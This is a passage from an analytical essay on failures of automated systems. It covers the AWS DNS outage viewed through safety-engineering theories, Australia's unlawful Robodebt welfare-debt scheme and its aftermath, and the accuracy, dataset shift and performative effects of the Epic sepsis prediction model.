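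That answer preserves the theory but narrows the range of accidents it covers. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that its ill-defined concepts leave even that category unclear. People have to judge whether an interaction was foreseeable, usually after the accident. The AWS fault could be judged foreseeable, because programmers have known about race conditions for decades, or unforeseeable, because this particular sequence surprised the company.

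### High-reliability research and the limits of redundancy

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents, such as American air traffic control and the crews of two aircraft carriers. They attributed this safety to training, constant attention to small problems, letting the people with the relevant expertise decide, and redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, so one person's mistake need not cause a crash.

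The three Enactors were also redundant. AWS had three so that address updates would continue if one broke down, but the race condition needed two of them. A single Enactor, applying one plan at a time, could not have been overtaken by another. The third Enactor could not take over from the other two, because the inconsistent state blocked them all. As Leveson and colleagues explain, redundancy protects against random failures of individual components but not against errors in the design of the system.

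Redundancy has also contributed to accidents in physical systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. On the space shuttle Challenger, the presence of a second rubber seal behind the first helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. The first seal's failure led to the second's.

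AWS had a similar problem with its customer support site. The site switched to another region as planned. AWS had designed it to bypass a program that handles account data if that program's responses failed, but the program returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

Backups worked well when they could fail independently of the original. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes took longer to pass to and from Northern Virginia.

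The recovery supports high-reliability research more than the first fault does. Even an attentive person could not have caught the deletion as it happened, but a rehearsed procedure might have saved much of the time between 2:25 am, when the lease managers began to malfunction, and 4:14 am, when engineers started restarting them. AWS is now building tests of that recovery process.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues doubt that the lessons of high-reliability research apply to most other organisations. High-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good safety records, so they cannot show that the practices they saw produced those records. Other organisations with the same practices may have done badly. The organisations studied also understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety was often their main purpose. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can postpone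 a landing. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which leaves time and room to correct a mistake. The group therefore concludes that these safe, loosely coupled systems support Perrow's argument.

A high-reliability researcher could answer that controllers have to maintain the distance between aircraft constantly, which takes training and attention. A case at Google shows that slack is of little use when nobody is watching. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, describes a program that reduces the computing capacity reserved for services that seem not to need it. In 2021 the program received incorrect figures and scheduled a cut that would leave a critical service short of capacity. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never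 notified anyone. The cut eventually took effect and caused a significant outage.

### Safety as a set of designed constraints

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues argue that Perrow and his critics both confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers had expected. The software took the signal to mean the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. According to Leveson and her colleagues, the legs, the software and the engines all performed as specified, but the designers had failed to account for how they would interact.

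In Leveson's method, engineers first identify states the system must never enter. They turn these into constraints and work out which person, program or organisation enforces each one. Each of these controllers needs a goal, the power to act, an accurate model of the system, and feedback that keeps the model accurate. The delayed Enactor had outdated information about which plan was in force. Leveson and colleagues also cite a suggestion that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers run the same process, as the Enactors did.

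A simple rule against deleting a plan that is in use could have prevented the empty record, and so could a rule against any change that leaves the main address empty. Like the capital limit that Knight lacked, the second rule would work without anyone foreseeing the fault, in this case a race condition. Dulac and colleagues make the same point about lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink. Because such rules were possible, there is good reason to doubt that the outage was inevitable.

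The load balancer failures are the best support for Perrow's side of the argument. The health-check system was enforcing a sensible constraint, that no traffic should go to broken equipment, but it acted on bad information and took working equipment out of service. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way. The limit would be a second constraint added to control the first, which is the kind of addition Perrow warned about.

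Leveson and her colleagues can answer that their method is designed to find this kind of bad feedback, and that the best safety measures often remove parts and connections instead of adding them. They concede that simpler, more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Perrow had said much the same about redesigning dangerous systems, so on this point he and they differ mainly over how often the added safety is worth the lost efficiency.

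The evidence that the method works on large computer systems is encouraging, but it comes from people who use the method. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems each took a few weeks of engineers' time and together uncovered hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused an outage. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) mentions one engineer who has applied it and a related method to dozens of critical systems inside Google over five years. Neither source compares the number of outages with and without the method.

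Leveson's argument is stronger than Perrow's on the empty DNS record, because a simple rule would have prevented it. Perrow's is more persuasive on the twelve hours that followed, when several mechanisms that each made sense alone interfered with one another.

### Dependence on one supplier

AWS's customers could not see the fault or correct the address record, and for much of the night they could not even open a support case. Some companies run their telephone lines on a service called Amazon Connect. They lost control of these lines, and people who rang them heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

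The outage affected some AWS customers more than others. Those whose servers were already running, or who had copies of their data in other regions, could keep much of their work going. But the regions were less separate than they appeared. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management site from other regions until 1:25 am. Redshift users around the world had queries fail because a defect made the service look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. A customer could therefore have moved everything out of that region and still depended on it without knowing.

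The outage does not show that companies would do better with their own servers. Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, put AWS's availability at 99.84 per cent over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95 per cent over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the year, roughly the length of this one outage, and about 22 hours in five years. Many companies might do worse on their own, but checking this would require equivalent figures for companies that run their own servers. Using a second supplier would remove the dependence on AWS's address records, but it would also require software to keep two sets of data synchronised and decide when to switch between suppliers.

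Average availability also doesn't show how many customers lose service at the same time. If a hundred hospitals each lose their computers for 14 hours on different days, neighbouring hospitals can take their urgent patients. If they all depend on one supplier and lose their computers on the same night, the average is the same, but there is no other hospital to take the patients.

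## Australia's Robodebt scheme: welfare debts raised by automated calculation

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people who relied on its welfare payments that it had overpaid them and wanted the money back. It calculated many of the debts by spreading a person's income evenly over a period, a method that was inaccurate and unlawful.

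The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened and why it lasted so long. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface and overview of her findings, in which she calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### What the compliance officers used to do

The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law, while the Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink and recovered overpayments. For years, Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate further.

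Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If they could not resolve the mismatch, the officer required the employer to give more exact details of what it had paid. If the department raised a debt, it did so only after these checks.

Robodebt removed the officer from nearly all of this process. A computer compared the two sets of figures, and recipients got a letter telling them to explain any difference online. If a recipient did not reply, gave an explanation the department rejected, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system averaged the total and calculated a debt. Nobody had to contact the employer. This reversed the burden of proof, because recipients now had to show that they did not owe money. The department could also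 add a ten per cent penalty without establishing that the person had failed to report anything.

The first stage covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, 14 times as many as officers used to review. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, the same number as the files it used to examine in a year.

But the error came from the rule for calculating debts, not from the computer. In 2015 Human Services ran a pilot and a manual version of the program, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures when a recipient did not respond. Automation made it practical to apply that rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

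### The flaw in income averaging

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. The tax office's data often could not show fortnightly earnings, because employers only had to report the financial year in which a person worked, not the exact dates.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, earning nothing. She declares her income correctly, and her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The automated calculation divides that evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

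Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (these rates are invented). A fortnightly income of A$1,000 is A$800 over the threshold, which would cut her benefit by A$400. Although she owes nothing, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$5,200 over 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,720, including the penalty.

Averaging can also miss a real debt. Under the same invented rates, a man who is on benefit all year earns A$400 every second fortnight and declares none of it. He is overpaid A$100 in each of those fortnights. But his earnings average A$200 a fortnight, too little to reduce his benefit, so the system finds no overpayment.

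The method gives the right answer if a person earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. According to a summary of the Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officers had sometimes used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the income was regular. The summary also reports that Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014, and that just over 95 per cent differed. The department had these results before the scheme began and did not need a specialist to interpret them. A recipient with a full set of payslips could also find the fault using a pocket calculator.

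### Why the government automated the work

In its 2015 budget, the government estimated that a package of welfare measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The plan depended on keeping recipients online and away from staff. Ministers also presented the scheme as fair to taxpayers. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

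The Commission rejected the reasoning behind the savings. Officials had assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches were debts, but a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, and those files probably contained most of the money. The online system then worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it became clear that the government would never reach its target. Holmes also found that the evidence of fraud in the welfare system was minuscule.

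Most people who went through the online system had debts based on averaging: 99,404 people, or 76 per cent, by 27 January 2017. Yet officials later defended averaging as a "last resort" that they used only when a recipient had failed to provide anything better. Their defence has some merit, because some people did owe money and an agency has to be able to close a case when nobody answers its letters.

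The department could also have obtained better evidence by using its legal powers to get payroll details from employers, as its officers had done for years. It used those powers again when Deanna Amato, a former student, took it to court over a debt of just over A$3,200. According to Progress in Political Economy, Centrelink cut the debt to A$1.48 once it had her employers' records. A later information request showed that it had underpaid her by A$480.

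### Notice, reasons and a chance to object

Robodebt mainly damaged the autonomy of the people it made decisions about, rather than that of its operators or the institution. To contest a decision, a person has to know about it, know what it is based on, and have a practical way to put their case to someone who can change it. Welfare recipients often had none of these.

Many people never received notice. The department wrote to the postal address or online account it had on file, but some of them had left the welfare system years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of the people it wrote to contacted the department. At that rate, if it sent 20,000 letters a week, it would average the incomes of 12,000 people a week by default. Amato learned of her debt only when the government took her income tax refund of around A$1,700.

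Even people who read the letter could be misled. It asked them to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and many did, because the annual total was correct. The letter did not warn them that the department would spread this total over the whole period and use it to raise a debt.

The debt notices did not explain how the department had reached its figure, so a very simple calculation was as hard to challenge as the output of a neural network. If the notice sent to the woman in the example had included one extra line saying that she earned A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, she would have seen the error at once.

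Recipients who understood the claim had to find payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. The online system sometimes went down, and nobody had tested its screens on users before the launch. The letters' designers had deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to force recipients online, and the department told its compliance officers to send recipients there too. The officers therefore lost much of their freedom to resolve cases themselves.

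### The warnings and what became of them

A recipient's successful objection usually corrected one debt without changing the rule. Lawyers, welfare organisations and tribunals warned about the rule itself from the beginning. The dates below are from the Commission's account.

| Date | Warning | Response | Time until averaging ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Human Services kept averaging but removed it from the wording of the proposal | About 5 years |
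| December 2016 to January 2017 | The Australian Council of Social Service and the press described false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics | Almost 3 years |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, wrote in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had the draft completed and did not act on it | 15 months |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no legal basis for relying on averages in a case before the court | Human Services recalculated that debt and sought more advice | 8 months |
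| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, said that averages alone could not prove a debt | A minister announced the end of the practice on 19 November | 2 months |

The Australian government had years to stop using a method whose fault its own lawyers had described before the scheme began, whereas staff at Knight Capital had 45 minutes to find a fault they did not understand. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned Robodebt or changed it drastically at the beginning of 2017, when the harm was obvious. The government had even extended the scheme to later financial years.

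The lawyers' first warning changed what the documents said but not the plan itself. A briefing in February 2015 told Morrison that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet weeks later said that no new law was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change. It did not mention averaging, so ministers who were unaware of the earlier briefing had no reason to ask about averaging. The Commission held that Morrison, who knew of the briefing, should have asked why the proposal no longer called for a new law.

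The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government departments, asked in 2017 whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services sent him new advice from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law or court decision. When he pressed for the earlier advice, senior officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to fix the problem it raised. His April 2017 report found technical faults but said the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers then cited the report to critics as proof that the scheme was legal.

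Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual decisions, cancelled debts because an average by itself was not evidence of what someone had earned. Human Services disagreed and should have referred these rulings to Social Services to consider an appeal. Instead, it complied with each ruling and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that people in their position had won.

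One ruling eventually got Social Services' attention in 2018, partly because the tribunal member had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. Together, the ruling and the article prompted the department to ask Clayton Utz for its opinion. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney described Robodebt as a complete breakdown of the checks that should have held the government to account.

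A court challenge could also clear one person's debt without a ruling on the method. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of over A$3,700, Centrelink reduced it to around A$600 within a week and then accepted that she owed nothing. As a result, no judge ruled on averaging in her case, which left the method in place for several more months. Only Amato's case led the Federal Court to declare that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

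Perrow's theory explains little about Robodebt, because the main defect was easy to see, although the computer system also had some technical faults, such as counting earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Robodebt was not quite a set-and-forget deployment in the usual sense either, because officials stayed involved. They removed the routine human review that would have caught false debts, then resisted the outside reviews that took its place. Some of this went well beyond neglect, since the Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

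### The people affected and the money

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, or roughly A$1,970 each. These totals come from Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, and are slightly higher than the Commission's. In 2020 the government announced it would refund the money and cancel the outstanding debts.

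Refunds could not undo the harm people had already suffered. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Struggling families received debt notices at Christmas, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the Commission took evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Beach wrote that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented.

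The Commission also considered people who really had been overpaid. They too received sudden demands for money they might have spent years earlier, with no clear explanation of what they owed or why. Nobody knows how many of the debts were too small to be worth collecting.

### Compensation, corruption findings and reform

Recipients had started a class action on the day the government stopped averaging, and the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. The Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious allegation, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

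Two of the claimants sought to reopen the case, and the government agreed to a second settlement in 2025. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government took money can choose a fixed A$1,750. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show a loss, and anyone eligible can submit evidence for an individual assessment instead. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the debt contributed to the death. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the officials had committed the alleged wrong, though Beach thought the case against them grew stronger from 2017.

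People had to register to share in the money, and about 125,000 did, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than a third of the number of people the government had wrongly billed. One objector told the court that the people most in need of compensation were unlikely to realise they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it. In the original scheme, too, people lost money by not answering a letter. However, most of the new payments require some action from the claimant, because a computer record of a debt does not show how much it hurt the person.

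The National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, the NACC found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone for criminal prosecution, explaining that key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial, as quoted in the Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*.

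An outside reviewer who depends on the department for documents can reach the wrong conclusion about even a simple rule. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's first-level welfare decisions be published. Where the government automates decisions, the Commission wanted people to have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also wanted departments to release their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and asked the government to consider having a body audit such systems. It said collection should normally stop while a person disputes a debt.

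The government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations in full or in principle, but has been slower to carry them out. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, criticised a program that determines how much home care the government will fund for an older person. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, he found no meaningful public explanation of how the program turns an assessor's answers into a result, and found that the responsible department had not carried out the Robodebt recommendations on transparency. The assessors, who meet the older people in person, cannot change the result even when they consider it clinically wrong. Under a procedure announced in July, they can refer a mistake to the department, but Anderson doubted that this was enough and called for the law to be changed so that they can correct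 it themselves.

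## The Epic sepsis model: a medical prediction tool after deployment

Staff in American hospitals can disregard the computer that warns them about sepsis, a freedom Australia's aged-care assessors lack with theirs. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to a severe infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, but early on doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis or something else. Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, says in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the university's research institute IHPI, that doctors can be certain only afterwards.

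### From a score to an alert

More than half of US hospitals and health systems keep patient records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The program reads each patient's record about every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100, which Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. To calculate the score, the program multiplies each item in the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

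Each hospital chooses the score at which the program sends an alert. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. What happens after an alert also varies. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined children's emergency departments that used a different model. There, an alert interrupted the nurse at the screen and prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick team discussion of the patient. The alert does not order any drugs, and clinicians keep full authority over treatment, but the alerts take up their attention.

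### The 2021 test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (about 7 per cent).

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would have 0.5. The Epic model's was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

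At Michigan's threshold of 6, the results for every 1,000 hospital stays look like this (rounding puts some totals out by one).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| **No alert** | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| **Total** | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Seven out of eight alerts were false, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Staff had already given antibiotics promptly in most of the 22 cases it caught, so in only about five of the 1,000 stays did the model flag a patient with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly.

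So many false alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to dismiss real warnings along with the false ones. The Michigan figures show how heavy the burden of alerts would be, but they do not measure how often fatigued staff ignored an alert.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

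A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more sepsis. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. The 183 patients matter a great deal if an alert would have brought them treatment sooner, but to find them, staff would have had to investigate 6,971 flagged stays, or about 38 for each such patient.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

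Singh attributes the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by treating it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs include information about the outcome it is meant to predict.

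Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood test or an antibiotic order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. Part of the drop may be because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay.

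The first version performed poorly on this test from the start, so drift does not explain these results. A hospital could have discovered the weakness by running the model on its own patients for a few months with the alerts switched off. Many hospitals install such tools without testing them locally, which is neglect even in a field as complex as medicine.

### How a fixed model becomes wrong

A model that passes a local test can still become unreliable later, even if nobody changes it. Let x stand for everything the record shows about a patient, and let y be 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The data a hospital produces depend on two things:

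P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is the mix of patients, and P(y | x) is the chance of sepsis for a patient with a given record. The model estimated P(y | x) from past patients and keeps using that estimate.

**The mix of patients changes.** P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a hospital has 100 very sick patients, who all trigger alerts, and 900 others, who never do. If it sends 500 of the others home, the share of patients with alerts rises from 10 to 20 per cent, even though no remaining patient's risk has changed. A model may also be less accurate for a type of patient that was rare in its training data, and its errors matter more when more of those patients arrive.

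**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), here the probability of disease given a patient's signs. Suppose 20 in 100 patients with a fever and a fast pulse used to have bacterial sepsis. Then the wards fill with patients who have a virus that causes the same signs, and only 5 in 100 patients with those signs have bacterial sepsis. The model still gives them the old score, which is now four times too high.

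**Staff record things differently.** The meaning of x changes, even if the patients stay the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples. A hospital may adopt new diagnosis codes, or a more sensitive blood test may detect traces that the old one missed. A routine update to the record software can accidentally change the definition of a variable. Recorded outcomes can change too. Documented diagnoses of sepsis rose when insurers and public programmes began to pay differently for sepsis than for other causes of death.

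These changes often happen together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of new rules about which patients to include, which can change the mix of patients, how common the disease is and how it relates to the signs at once.

### The COVID-19 pandemic

The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. It counted at most one alert per patient per day and compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

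| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so fairly healthy patients had stayed away, but that explains only part of the rise. If none of the missing patients would ever have triggered an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share would have risen to 14 per cent. Their absence doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day.

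Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alarms at Michigan to concept shift, in this case a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The study of 24 hospitals more cautiously offers cancelled operations and sicker patients as possible reasons for the larger share of patients with alerts. It did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and the number of alerts alone cannot show which explanation is right. Singh is an author of both papers, so the difference reflects the available evidence more than a disagreement between researchers.

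It is also uncertain how many of the extra alerts were false, because the coronavirus itself can cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28 per cent of infected patients' stays at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert for such a patient could be correct but of little use, since hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections.

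Michigan's pause is a good example of human control working. Nurses noticed the problem, a committee had the authority to act on it, and switching off the alerts was safe because staff could still monitor patients in the usual way. Amazon's engineers had no such option when their database disappeared. But Michigan had resumed alerts from the first version before it moved to the second in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the first version's poor results.

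### When a prediction changes the outcome

Clinicians are supposed to act on a sepsis alert, and early treatment may prevent the sepsis it predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. A video site's prediction that a visitor will like a clip helps fulfil itself, because the site displays the clip prominently and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service's report that a road is clear negates itself by sending drivers there, as a sepsis alert does when early treatment prevents sepsis.

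Machine learning theory usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source, D. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings, because deploying a different model produces different data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced by its own use gives the same model.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients with certain signs would develop sepsis without early treatment. Suppose also that staff treat more of them early when the predicted risk is higher, and that this prevents 0.6 cases for each percentage point of predicted risk. If the model predicts p cases, 40 − 0.6p will occur.

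| Version of the model | Predicted cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone used it | 40 | 16 |
| Retrained once | 16 | 30 |
| Retrained twice | 30 | 22 |
| After many rounds | 25 | 25 |

The first model was right about the untreated risk, but anyone who checks its predictions against the records will conclude that it greatly overestimates the risk. The retrained model predicts a low risk, so staff relax and cases nearly double. The predictions then swing up and down until they settle at 25, where they match the outcome exactly, but nine more patients in every 100 have sepsis than under the first model. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such situations.

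The predictions settle because staff react moderately. If each point of predicted risk prevented more than one case, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle on one stable model, ε < γ/β. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much the slope of the model's error changes when the data change, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

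Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, an infection counts as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to do both. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the record will then show a case of sepsis that the model appears to have predicted. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a change in measured accuracy alone whether the model has become worse or its staff have changed what they do. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) identifies this as a central difficulty in checking medical models after launch.

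### The second version and its rivals

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, and it uses the Sepsis-3 definition. Each hospital can train it on data from its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the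 old version.

At Michigan, the new version would flag about 188 of every 1,000 patients at that setting and catch 25 of 41 sepsis cases. The alert burden is about the same as in the 2021 test, but the model catches three-fifths of cases instead of one-third. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients. As Epic advises, the new study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, which removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

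Hospitals still need to test the model locally, because the score threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

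Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts ran the new version silently before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At a balanced threshold, staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which is often the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. This was still far better than the first version's 0.47 in the similar test at Michigan.

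Several hospitals and universities have built rival tools. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested one of them, Duke Health's Sepsis Watch, in the emergency departments of another health system (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that Sepsis Watch and two other leading tools generally have higher published accuracy than Epic's new version. But such rankings are weak evidence because, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, the results depend heavily on how common sepsis is among the patients and how researchers define it.

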